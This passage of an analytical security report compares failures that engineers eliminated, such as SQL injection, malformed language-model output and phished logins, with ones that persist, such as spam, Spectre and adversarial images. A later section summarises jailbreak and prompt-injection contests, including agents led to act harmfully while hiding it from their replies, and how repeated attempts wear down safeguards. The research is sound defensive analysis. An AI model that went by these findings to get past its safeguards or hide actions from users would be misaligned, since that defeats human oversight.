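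Plugin developers are often slow to fix even the flaws reported to them. Patchstack (2026) found that 46 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2025 had no fix by the time they became public, so site owners couldn't protect themselves by updating. The kind of AI translation that moved Bun to Rust in 11 days could make repairs much cheaper, but an abandoned plugin has no one to order the work, check it and release the result.

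### Missing authorization

Suppose a medical clinic has a website where receptionists can cancel any appointment. The developer hides the "cancel" button from patients but forgets to make the server enforce the same restriction. A patient who sends the same request without using the button can cancel a stranger's appointment. The login system works, and the server can identify which patient sent the request, but it never checks whether that patient is allowed to cancel that appointment.

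Google could build its protection against SQL injection into a type because the rule is the same in every program: a user's input must never become part of a command. Rules about permission vary from program to program. In a clinic's software, a patient may see their own records, a doctor may see those of their own patients, and a receptionist may see appointment times but no diagnoses. A parent may see a child's records up to an age that depends on local law. A compiler or general-purpose scanner can't work out these rules from the code, so someone who understands the clinic has to write them down.

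Tools can still help. A web framework can refuse every request unless the developer has stated who may make it. If the developer of the clinic's site forgets to state who may cancel appointments, the receptionists can't cancel them and will complain. The oversight causes an obvious malfunction instead of a hidden security hole, much as Rust turns a bad memory access into an error. But the developer can still state the wrong rule, such as one that lets any logged-in user cancel any appointment. MITRE counts that as a different weakness, incorrect authorization, which ranks 17th. Better tools could prevent many cases of missing authorization but leave incorrect authorization almost untouched.

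Missing authorization rose from 36th in MITRE's ranking of software weaknesses in 2019 to 11th in 2023, according to MITRE's *Trends in Real-World CWEs* (2023). It was ninth in 2024 and fourth in 2025. The last jump partly reflects a change of method described in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). MITRE used to merge many narrow categories into broader ones, but it stopped in 2025. For example, two kinds of buffer overflow now have their own places on the list, which probably helped push the broader out-of-bounds write category down from second to fifth. The earlier climb is harder to explain by a change of method, though closer scrutiny of plugins may have contributed to it. As with SQL injection, the ranking can't show whether the average website is getting worse.

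### Spectre

A processor can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from main memory. When a program reaches a test, such as whether a list has an item 50, the processor may have to wait for the data it needs to decide. Modern processors guess the answer and carry on, which saves time when the guess is right. If it is wrong, they throw away the results and take the other path.

The discarded work leaves a trace because any data the processor fetched stays for a while in a small, fast store called the cache. A program can tell whether something is in the cache by timing how long it takes to read. In January 2018 researchers from Google, several universities and security companies announced that an attacker could use these traces to work out a program's secret data, a flaw they named Spectre. Security engineers call this kind of indirect leak a side channel.

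Spectre undermined some of the protections that make software safe by construction. A memory-safe language always checks correctly whether a program may read a list item, but the processor may already have read a forbidden item while guessing the result of the check. Secret data can then leak because the designers of the check did not account for timing.

Processor makers could end the problem by having processors wait at every test, but computers would become far slower, which customers wouldn't accept. Engineers have instead blocked the most dangerous cases one at a time. For example, Google's Chrome browser began running each website in a separate process, so that the memory a malicious page could read would contain little of value. This increased Chrome's memory use by roughly a tenth. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a variant called Retbleed could get around one of the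 most widely used defences on some processors, and measured slowdowns of 14 to 39 per cent from the new fixes. Researchers there published further variants in 2025.

Few if any criminal attacks using Spectre have come to light. Stealing data this way takes skill and patience, and attackers usually have easier options. The weakness has lasted, but so far the slowdown from patching it has done more harm than the theft of data.

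### Spam

Bill Gates predicted in 2004 that spam would be solved within two years. Email providers have since become very good at filtering it out, but people still send it. The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam made up about 47 per cent of all email in 2024.

Spam has no technical feature that sets it apart from other email. An advertisement that one person signed up for may be a nuisance to another. A filter therefore has to estimate how likely a message is to be unwanted. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham described a filter that learned from his own mail which words were typical of spam. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no genuine ones. Senders responded by misspelling those words, adding passages of innocent text and putting their message in a picture. Developers retrained their filters on the new examples, and the senders changed their messages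 again.

Neither side has won because sending email costs so little. Let f be the share of messages that filters block, c the chance that a delivered message leads to a sale, v the income from a sale and k the cost of sending one message. The sender's average profit per message is:

profit = (1 − f) × c × v − k

Spam is profitable as long as the average message earns more than it costs to send. In 2008 researchers in Berkeley and San Diego infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to a harmless imitation of the seller's shop. Nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, worth less than $3,000. That is under a thousandth of a cent per message, so the business could survive only if sending a message cost even less.

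If a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of spam instead of 99 per cent, the sender earns a tenth as much per message, which ought to put many senders out of business. But no filter can block all spam without also blocking mail that people want, and the remaining senders look for cheaper ways to send or more profitable things to offer, such as fraud, which can bring in far more per victim than selling pills. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malicious software, and most of its users rarely think about spam any more. The harm to a typical user has fallen a great deal even though the senders never stopped, but it will stay low only while somebody keeps updating the filters.

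### Social engineering

Social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away information, access or money, is much older than computers. An organisation can't prevent it by telling employees to ignore requests, because answering customers, suppliers and managers is a large part of their work. A good forgery looks like a genuine request, and the employee often has only a few seconds to judge it.

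Many employers rely on training to protect against phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or give up a password. The training seems to help very little. In an eight-month randomised experiment, researchers at UC San Diego sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system. Employees who received training fell for them only about 1.7 percentage points less often than those who did not.

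Phishing for passwords usually involves a fake login page. To make a stolen password less useful, many sites also text the user a code and ask for it at login. Google launched this option in February 2011 and cites research that such codes can block all automated attacks, 99 per cent of bulk phishing and 66 per cent of attacks aimed at a particular person. But someone who believes a fake page is real will type the code there as well as the password, and the attacker can enter both on the real site before the code expires.

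### How security keys bind a login to the true site

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or communicates with a phone. It recognises the site so that the user doesn't have to. When Ana registers her security key with her bank, the device creates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to the bank. It also ties this pair to the bank's address, bank.example.

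Each time Ana logs in, four things happen:

1. The bank sends her browser a random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to and passes both to the security key.
3. The key looks for a private key tied to that address and uses it to produce a signature, a value that nobody could compute without the private key.
4. The bank uses the public key to check that the signature covers both its own random number and its own address.

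Suppose a convincing email sends Ana to an imitation of her bank's site at bank-login.example. Even if she is fooled, her browser gives her security key the address it is really connected to, as it does at every login. The key has no private key for that address, so it produces no signature. The attacker can pass along the real bank's random number, but any signature made on the imitation site would cover the wrong address. Ana also has no code that the attacker could trick her into reading out or typing in.

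In 2019, Google and researchers from New York University and UC San Diego completed a year-long study of large-scale and targeted attacks on accounts. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. People who choose security keys are probably more careful than average, and Google's summary doesn't say how many of them the study covered, so this result doesn't give an upper limit on the true rate of successful phishing. The keys' design is a better reason for confidence than this result, because it explains why a deceived user would still be safe. Google has issued keys to its own workforce since 2013 and now requires everyone with access to its systems to use one.

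The condition that users relied *only* on security keys matters because if Ana's bank also lets her log in with a password and a texted code, an attacker can send her to an imitation page that asks for those. Her account gets the full benefit of a security key only after the bank stops accepting the old method. In 2023, after studying break-ins by a group called Lapsus$, a US government review board called for wide adoption of the standard behind security keys and an end to texted codes.

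Many people did not want to buy and carry a separate device. Passkeys use the same method but store the private key on a phone or computer, where the user unlocks it with a fingerprint or face. Google began offering them by default in October 2023, and reported in 2024 that people had used them more than 2.5 billion times across over 750 million accounts. Most users find them easier than passwords.

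### What attackers turned to instead

Attackers who can't phish a login can try to persuade staff to reset it. Even a security key doesn't protect an account if staff can be persuaded to remove the key. In September 2023 a group broke into MGM Resorts, an American casino company, reportedly after phoning its IT help desk and pretending to be an employee. The company estimated the cost at about $100 million.

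Other attackers wait until the user has logged in. At login, a website gives the browser a small file, called a session cookie, so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Malicious software on the user's computer can send a copy of that file to the attacker, who can continue the session from elsewhere. Attackers also trick users into approving a malicious app's request for access to their account. Users do this on the real site, so checking the site's address doesn't reveal the fraud.

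Fraudsters can also ask for money directly instead of taking over an account. In business email compromise, they impersonate a manager or supplier and request a payment. The FBI received reports of about $2.8 billion in losses from this fraud in 2024. Early that year, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues.

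Some of these attacks take more work than sending a million links to a fake login page, so security keys probably reduced the total harm as well as redirecting it. But they protect only the login. The employee at Arup was authorized to use the payment system, so a security key would have made no difference. A company can limit such losses by requiring a second person to confirm large payments by calling a phone number already on file. This works even when the first person believes the request is real.

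## Earlier AI failures that were removed, and one that was not

Developers often feed a language model's output into another program. For example, a shop might use a model to read emailed orders and pass each one to the shop's stock system. The orders must be in a fixed format, often JSON, which arranges labelled values with brackets, quotation marks and commas. Most programs reject JSON with a missing bracket, even though a person could still read it. Early models made such mistakes often enough that developers wrote extra code to catch bad output and ask the model again.

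### Malformed output

A developer describes the required format in a schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a schema that allows exactly one field, "value", which must hold a number. The output `{"value": 7}` fits this schema, but `{"value": "7"}` doesn't, because the quotation marks turn the number into text.

A technique called constrained decoding prevents the model from breaking the schema:

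1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines what may come next at any point.
2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero, and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and goes back to step 2.

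At the start, the model may produce `{` but not a letter. Suppose the output has reached `{"value": ` and the model considers three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Before | Allowed? | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| `7` | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| `8` | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |

Without the constraint, the model would probably have opened a quotation mark and broken the schema. The constraint divides each allowed token's original probability by the total for all allowed tokens, here 0.4.

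In August 2024 OpenAI published results from its own test on complicated schemas. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the schema less than 40 per cent of the time. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to follow schemas, did so 93 per cent of the time, and adding the constraint raised this to 100 per cent. OpenAI considered 93 per cent too low for dependable applications. At that rate, if failures are independent, a program that needs 20 valid outputs in a row would get them only 23 per cent of the time.

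Willison pointed out that open-source tools had offered the same guarantee before OpenAI did, for models whose weights anyone can download, whereas OpenAI's earlier JSON features usually worked but came with no guarantee. By late 2025 several common programs for running models supported constrained decoding, according to *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025). In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, four models produced valid output on 11 to 13 tasks and the fifth on all 14, while with it all five did so every time. The faster of the two tools tested slowed most of the models by less than 4 per cent.

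A design change therefore removed malformed output, much as Google's query type removed SQL injection. The constraint prevents formatting errors by design wherever developers turn it on, except that in OpenAI's version the output can still break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit halfway through.

### Valid format, wrong content

The constraint guarantees only the format. Some of Chavan's models wrote the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and the constraint fixed this completely. But another task required a model to search the web and send an email, and the smallest model always requested only the search. This output was valid because the schema didn't require both requests. A slightly larger model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

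A badly designed schema can force a model to invent a value. If a field must hold a number and the document contains none, every valid output includes a made-up number. OpenAI's sample schema for meeting notes avoids this by allowing a task's due date to be "null", which means "no value" in JSON.

Researchers disagree about whether the constraint also makes answers worse. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that Hermes 4 405B, a large open model, got 92.5 per cent of its first attempts right in ordinary JSON but 35.0 per cent under a strict constraint. *Constrained Decoding* (2026), however, proves that the constraint does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same.

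The formula above shows why that should be so. Z is never more than 1, so dividing by it makes each allowed token at least as likely as before, and therefore every valid answer too, including the correct one. But the prompt and format often change. Models tend to do better when they write out their reasoning first, and a strict format may leave no room for it. In the Hermes benchmark, constrained runs on one kind of record used about half as many tokens as ordinary ones, so the prompts or outputs probably differed. Developers can avoid some of the loss by adding a field for reasoning before the answer, as OpenAI suggests.

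### Arithmetic slips

A model that adds numbers by predicting tokens can get a digit wrong. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 got nearly all two-digit additions right but only about one in ten five-digit ones. Four years later, OpenAI still warned that a model using its structured outputs might get a step of an equation wrong.

Developers have dealt with arithmetic errors mainly by having the model write a formula or a short program, which ordinary software then runs. The software adds numbers of any length correctly, but the model can still set up the wrong calculation, for instance by adding a discount instead of subtracting it. It can also make arithmetic mistakes when it doesn't use the tool, though better training has made these rarer.

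### Glitch tokens

According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), some tokens can lead a model to produce repetitive, nonsensical or unrelated text. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", originally a Reddit username.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) traces the problem to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build it separately from the model, using a smaller collection of text. A string may be common enough in that collection to get its own token but appear rarely or never in the model's training text. The model then learns almost nothing about what the token means.

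Glitch tokens still occur in recent open models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by asking them to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Between 12 and 20 per cent of the tokens failed at least one test. This is a broad definition of a glitch token, because a model receives a token as a single unit and may struggle to spell even a familiar one. But some of the failures matter in ordinary use. When asked about "fortawesome", one model described a game about building forts. With a space after "fort", it correctly described a library of icons.

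Tang and colleagues tried to repair two models by stopping the tokenizer from producing glitch tokens, but this increased the total number of failing tokens. Tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, and a glitch token may be a step towards a normal one, as "rastructure" is towards "Infrastructure". Deleting the merges that produce glitch tokens repaired about 40 per cent of them but broke 6 to 10 per cent of the normal tokens, which are far more numerous.

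Their own method keeps the existing tokenizer and, just before the text reaches the model, replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string and have passed a set of tests. This repaired 85 per cent of glitch tokens on average and left normal tokens unchanged. The share of the vocabulary that failed fell from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent. A few tokens have no alternative spelling, and developers have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever they change the model.

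The evidence that the problem persists in the leading closed models is weak. Tang and colleagues say it persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but their source for GPT-6 is a user's report of endless repetition. Their source for Opus 5 is *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a LessWrong post about a short phrase made of ordinary words. Its author thinks the model treats the phrase as an unfinished prompt and continues it. Neither report gives evidence of a token missing from the training data.

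### Repetition loops

A model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words. Each repetition makes the phrase more typical of the text so far, so the model is more likely to produce it again. Developers reduce this by lowering the probability of recently used tokens, or by having the model pick at random among the likely tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one.

Developers could make exact loops impossible by forbidding any repeated run of, say, ten tokens, but then the model couldn't write out a song with a chorus or quote the same contract clause twice. Most developers instead accept a small risk of loops and limit the length of replies. If the report about GPT-6 is accurate, loops still happen, though one report isn't enough to tell how often.

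### Adversarial examples in images

Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, have a problem that is much harder to fix. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people wouldn't notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The classifier receives each picture as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, which give the brightness of each colour at each point. The usual rule lets an attacker change every number by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. An attacker who can see inside the classifier calculates whether raising or lowering each number would make the correct label less likely, then changes them all accordingly.

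Small changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a classifier computed a score for "cat" by multiplying each number by a weight, with an average size of 0.1, and adding up the results. Changing one number by 0.03 would shift the score by about 0.003. Changing all 3,072 by that amount, each in the most damaging direction, would shift it by more than 9. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in roughly this way.

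Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined the set of all images that a classifier confidently labels as, for example, a cat. Real pictures of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways. The images in the classifier's set vary in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and most of them look like noise to a person. A set that large fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so a picture of a dog is always close to something the classifier would call a cat. Across 18 classifiers, those with smaller sets were harder to fool. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because training that makes a classifier harder to fool could also shrink the sets as a side effect.

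The main defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, the developer searches for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and then trains the classifier to give the altered picture its correct label. In symbols, the developer looks for the settings θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is a picture, y its correct label, δ a permitted change and L a measure of error. The search for δ usually takes ten steps, which makes each round of training about nine times as expensive.

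The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under a standard set of attacks. An ordinary classifier that labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly has a robust accuracy of zero. A model from 2018 reached 44 per cent and one from 2020 reached 66 per cent. The current best is 73.71 per cent, so progress has slowed, and attackers can still fool the leading model on about a quarter of the pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best figure is 42.66 per cent. The newest entries date from 2024, and someone may have done better since without submitting a model.

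Adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and found the robust ones on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models mislabel about 6 per cent of unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary model mislabels 0.5 per cent. A company that expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the protection doesn't justify twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures.

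More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading model on 300 million computer-generated pictures. They predicted from smaller training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level with current methods would take 25,000 top AI chips about 3,000 years. In a small study, people also scored only about 90 per cent on the altered pictures, because some of the changes had made the original label wrong. The leading model should therefore be judged against 90 per cent, and it is still about 16 points short of that.

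Many other defences seemed to work until researchers tested them properly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that researchers later broke with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. Four of the defences on RobustBench score below 2 per cent. *Position* (2025) attributes the slow progress on what it calls a "toy" problem partly to weak testing, and expects language models to be harder to secure because researchers can't define the task as clearly.

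Researchers can prove that no permitted change to a particular picture will alter a classifier's label for it. RobustBench lists one model from 2020 with such proofs for 32 per cent of the test pictures. These proofs hold even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the model mislabels more than half of the unaltered test pictures.

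## Features that separate the failures that went from those that stayed

Engineers ended telephone tone fraud, SQL injection in Google's applications and malformed output from language models. They haven't ended spam, payment fraud or adversarial images. Six questions might account for the difference:

1. Can a machine check a precise rule that defines the failure?
2. Do all the dangerous operations pass through a point where something can enforce that rule?
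3. Does the useful function survive the fix?
4. Does an opponent search for whatever remains?
5. Does one party control the platform and gain from fixing it?
6. How large is the installed base?

The table answers them for twelve past failures. The coding is this report's own, and a reader could reasonably dispute several entries.

| Failure | Checkable rule | Single checkpoint | Function survives | Opponent | One owner who gains | Installed base | Outcome |
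|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone tone fraud | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | large | gone |
| AutoRun infections | yes | yes | mostly | yes | yes | large | far fewer |
| SQL injection | yes | yes | yes | yes | at Google | large | gone at Google, common elsewhere |
| Cross-site scripting | yes | yes | yes | yes | at Google | large | rare at Google, common elsewhere |
| Memory errors | yes | yes | yes | yes | in part | very large | rare in newer languages, common in C and C++ |
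| Phished logins | yes | yes | yes | yes | in part | large | none found where users had only security keys |
| Malformed model output | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | small | gone where developers use the constraint |
| Missing authorization | no | in part | yes | yes | no | large | common |
| Spectre | yes | yes | no | yes | in part | large | still present, few known attacks |
| Spam | no | yes | in part | yes | in part | large | still sent, mostly filtered |
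| Payment fraud by impersonation | no | in part | in part | yes | in part | large | common |
| Adversarial images | no | yes | in part | yes | yes | small | reduced, still common |

For the seven failures from tone fraud to malformed output, the answers to the first three questions are all yes or nearly yes, and engineers have removed or sharply reduced each failure somewhere. The five failures that persist each fall short on at least one of those questions. The remaining features don't separate the two groups. For example, tone fraud went away despite a large installed base, while adversarial images persist even though each classifier has one owner and is easy to replace.

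### Whether a fix can exist

SQL injection and missing authorization rank second and fourth in MITRE's 2025 ranking. They occur in the same kinds of web program and involve the same kinds of developer and attacker. Google eliminated SQL injection in the applications it rebuilt, but nobody has reported doing the same for missing authorization.

The most likely reason some failures went away and others stayed is the kind of rule they break. Whether a query is safe depends on where its text came from. Kern points out that an ordinary string doesn't record this, but Google's special type does. A record of where text came from couldn't settle whether a receptionist may see a patient's diagnosis.

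The other successful fixes also check something about form or origin. A modern telephone exchange takes commands only from a separate channel, a security key compares web addresses, and constrained decoding looks up which tokens the grammar allows. None of these checks depends on working out what anyone means. A spam filter, by contrast, has to estimate whether the reader wants a message, and an accounts employee has to judge whether the finance director really sent a request.

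The comparison between malformed output and adversarial images is less tidy. Both are failures of trained models whose owners can inspect every input and output. A program can use a grammar to check whether output is valid JSON. The rule for images is roughly "give the right label to any picture that a person would still recognise", and a person has to apply it. Researchers usually substitute a limit on how much each pixel value may change, which a machine can check. But some changes within that limit alter what people see, and many changes outside it, such as turning the picture slightly, don't.

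This pair differs in other ways too. The format constraint has little downside, whereas adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Only the classifiers face an attacker, but that probably doesn't explain why one failure went and the other stayed. The constraint blocks forbidden tokens whoever wrote the prompt, so an attacker trying to produce a misplaced bracket would fail.

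Spectre has persisted despite a precise rule and a place to enforce it, because the complete fix would slow computers too much. Repetition loops in language models pose a similar problem on a smaller scale.

Microsoft's fix for AutoRun, by contrast, took away something that some customers used, and Microsoft went ahead because most people could do without it. So the answer to the third question depends partly on what people are willing to give up, which an engineer can't determine from the design and which can change. If criminals began stealing large sums through Spectre, for example, customers might accept slower computers.

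### An opponent who keeps trying

Telephone fraudsters, database attackers and phishers searched hard for weaknesses, but the fixes held where engineers applied them fully. A failure can therefore be fixed even when people are trying to exploit it, though their efforts make an incomplete fix much less useful.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in N tries is

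1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 per cent, this gives the 63 per cent already mentioned for 100 tries, and about 95 per cent for 300. A defence that cuts p to 0.1 per cent lowers the figure for 100 tries to about 10 per cent, but it returns to 63 per cent if the attacker can make 1,000 tries.

Real tries are not independent, so the success rate over many tries can be higher or lower than independence would predict. One reason is that some requests are harder to get through than others. If half of all harmful requests get through a model's safeguards 2 per cent of the time and the other half never do, the average success rate on a first try is still 1 per cent. But after 100 tries at each request, the attacker has succeeded with only 43 per cent of them, and no number of tries will raise that above 50 per cent.

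Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out what happens when the chance varies smoothly from one request to the next. They describe the variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that the attacker has not yet got through is then approximately

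C × N^(−α)

where C and α come from fitting the curve to test results. A low α means that many requests have a very small chance of success, so extra tries help slowly. If α is 0.4 and 60 per cent of requests have held out after 100 tries, about 24 per cent will hold out after 1,000. If every request had the same chance and tries were independent, the figure would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests on which an attack would succeed within 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A test that allows only one try per request can therefore rank both attacks and defences in the wrong order.

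The beta curve assumes that every request has some chance of success, however small, which implies that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with every request. That may be right for a safeguard that works by training, but it would be wrong for one that makes some attacks impossible.

Attackers also improve by learning and copying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. About 62,000 attempts (3.4 per cent) succeeded. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one success. When the organisers tested models with a selected set of the contest's attacks, most models failed on nearly all the target behaviours within ten queries. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest. The models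 date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the advantage of reusing a proven attack doesn't depend on a particular model.

In a later contest, attacks carried over in the same way among newer models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, the injected text had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on models from several companies, and a few skilled people had an outsized effect on the results.

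For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, as would be expected if the attempts were independent. But contestants could switch models or scenarios at any time, so the success rate could have stayed steady even if people were getting better at one task and then starting on a harder one. The contest also gave attackers more help than they would usually have, because they saw the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

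*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a study of another prompt-injection contest, shows the effect of skill more directly. Teams that eventually got past a defence made an average of 89, 159 or 506 tries before their first success, depending on which of three detectors they faced. The standard deviations were 426, 519 and 948, but they would be close to the averages if every try had the same chance of success. Pooling easy and hard tasks doesn't fully explain the gap, because on one task with one detector the average was 157 and the standard deviation 669. A few teams evidently took far longer than the rest, and the averages leave out those that never succeeded.

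The opponent's advantage doesn't depend on AI. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1 per cent chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which would take ten times as many hours. The argument works with either figure.)

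Anderson thought defenders could escape this problem if a single fix removed many bugs at once, as a new compiler might. The fix has to be thorough, because removing half the bugs only increases the time an attacker needs to find one from one year to two, while removing 99 per cent increases it to a hundred years. Defenders could never remove that many by hunting bugs individually, which is why fixes for whole classes of bugs, such as memory-safe languages, matter so much.

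### How far a fix spreads

How widely a fix spreads depends largely on who pays for it and who benefits. Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology, and gave cash-machine fraud as an example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

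These countries differed in other ways, so liability may not explain the whole gap. But the machines were broadly similar, so the banks that spent more and did worse were probably spending the money badly. Anderson's general point in *The Threat* is that things go wrong when one person guards a system and another pays if it fails.

If a WordPress plugin has an SQL injection flaw, its developer would have to do the work of fixing it, but the break-ins harm the owners and visitors of the websites that use it. Google, by contrast, would have borne much of the damage from its own flaws. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, expected such problems to grow as more systems combined machines whose owners have different interests.

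Buyers could correct this by paying more for safe products, if they could recognise them. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which sellers offer 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $2,000. At that price owners of good cars won't sell, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, if a company spends money removing a type of failure, customers may not pay for the improvement, and the company may lose the market to a rival that released its product sooner.

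The US agency CISA wants to change this by having customers ask suppliers which failure classes they have eliminated and write security requirements into contracts, according to Help Net Security. That seems more promising than the voluntary pledges CISA has relied on so far, though it helps only customers large enough to negotiate. Lord and colleagues add that there are some classes no company can eliminate alone, and that nobody can tell which ones need a coordinated effort until suppliers publish better data on what causes their flaws.

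Good incentives can't make up for a missing rule. The engineering firm Arup controlled its own payment system and stood to lose its own money, but the fraud still succeeded. Email providers have strong reasons to eliminate spam, but they have only managed to keep improving their filters.

Glitch tokens still turn up in recent open models, even though they have features that favour a fix. There is no opponent to defend against, a machine can test every token, and each model has one owner. A repair also exists that leaves normal tokens alone. Glitch tokens probably do too little damage for most developers to bother fixing them.

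The number of old systems still in use mainly affects how long a failure takes to remove, as the slow decline of tone fraud and AutoRun infections showed. Writing new code in memory-safe languages, as Android does, shortens that time, and using AI to translate old code cheaply can too.

### Grading flaws by how easily developers could prevent them

In January 2025 the NCSC published a method for deciding whether a software flaw is "forgivable". It replaces most of Christey's tests for "unforgivable" flaws with one test of how hard the flaw would have been to prevent.

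The method covers eleven preventive measures. Each gets a score from 1 to 3 for cost, for how widely developers understand it and for technical feasibility, with 1 the most favourable. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy, 5 or 6 as medium and 7 to 9 as hard. If any easy measure would have prevented a flaw, the flaw is unforgivable. Applied to four of the flaws in the earlier table, the NCSC's scores give these results:

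| Flaw | Easiest measure listed | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | checking or encoding input | 3 | easy |
| Missing authorization | exposing fewer features | 5 | medium |
| Cross-site scripting | using a vetted library or framework | 6 | medium |
| Use of released memory | choosing a safer language | 8 | hard |

At Google, cross-site scripting and memory errors went before missing authorization, even though missing authorization was scored as easier to prevent. The scores measure how hard a preventive step is for one development team, not whether it would eliminate the failure. Exposing fewer features leaves fewer places to forget a permission check, but developers can still forget the checks that remain. Switching to a memory-safe language is hard, but the new code then has almost no memory errors.

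The grades also depend on small choices. The NCSC's example of output encoding, an easy measure, is making text safe to put on a web page, which is the standard defence against cross-site scripting. Yet the NCSC doesn't list output encoding as a measure against that flaw. If it did, cross-site scripting would be graded unforgivable, as it was on Christey's list.

Finally, the scores assume that developers build the measure in from the beginning. The NCSC warns that cost and difficulty rise dramatically when developers add it later, so the scores don't cover systems already in use. The method can still serve its purpose of pressing suppliers to stop shipping flaws they could easily have avoided, but it wasn't designed to forecast which flaws will survive.

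### How much twelve cases can show

The first three features split the twelve cases perfectly, but whoever scored the features already knew the outcomes. With blind scoring, there would be only a 1 in 792 chance that seven successes scattered at random among the twelve cases would land on exactly the seven with favourable features. That calculation doesn't apply here.

A "no" under "checkable rule" means only that nobody has found a rule so far, and a clever redesign can turn it into a "yes". Someone filling in the table for phishing in 2005 would probably have put "no", because a fake login page is a deception and a machine can't tell an honest message from a dishonest one. They would have forecast that phished logins would persist. Security keys then removed the need to judge whether a page is genuine by checking whether its address matches the one the key was registered with, which a machine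 can do.

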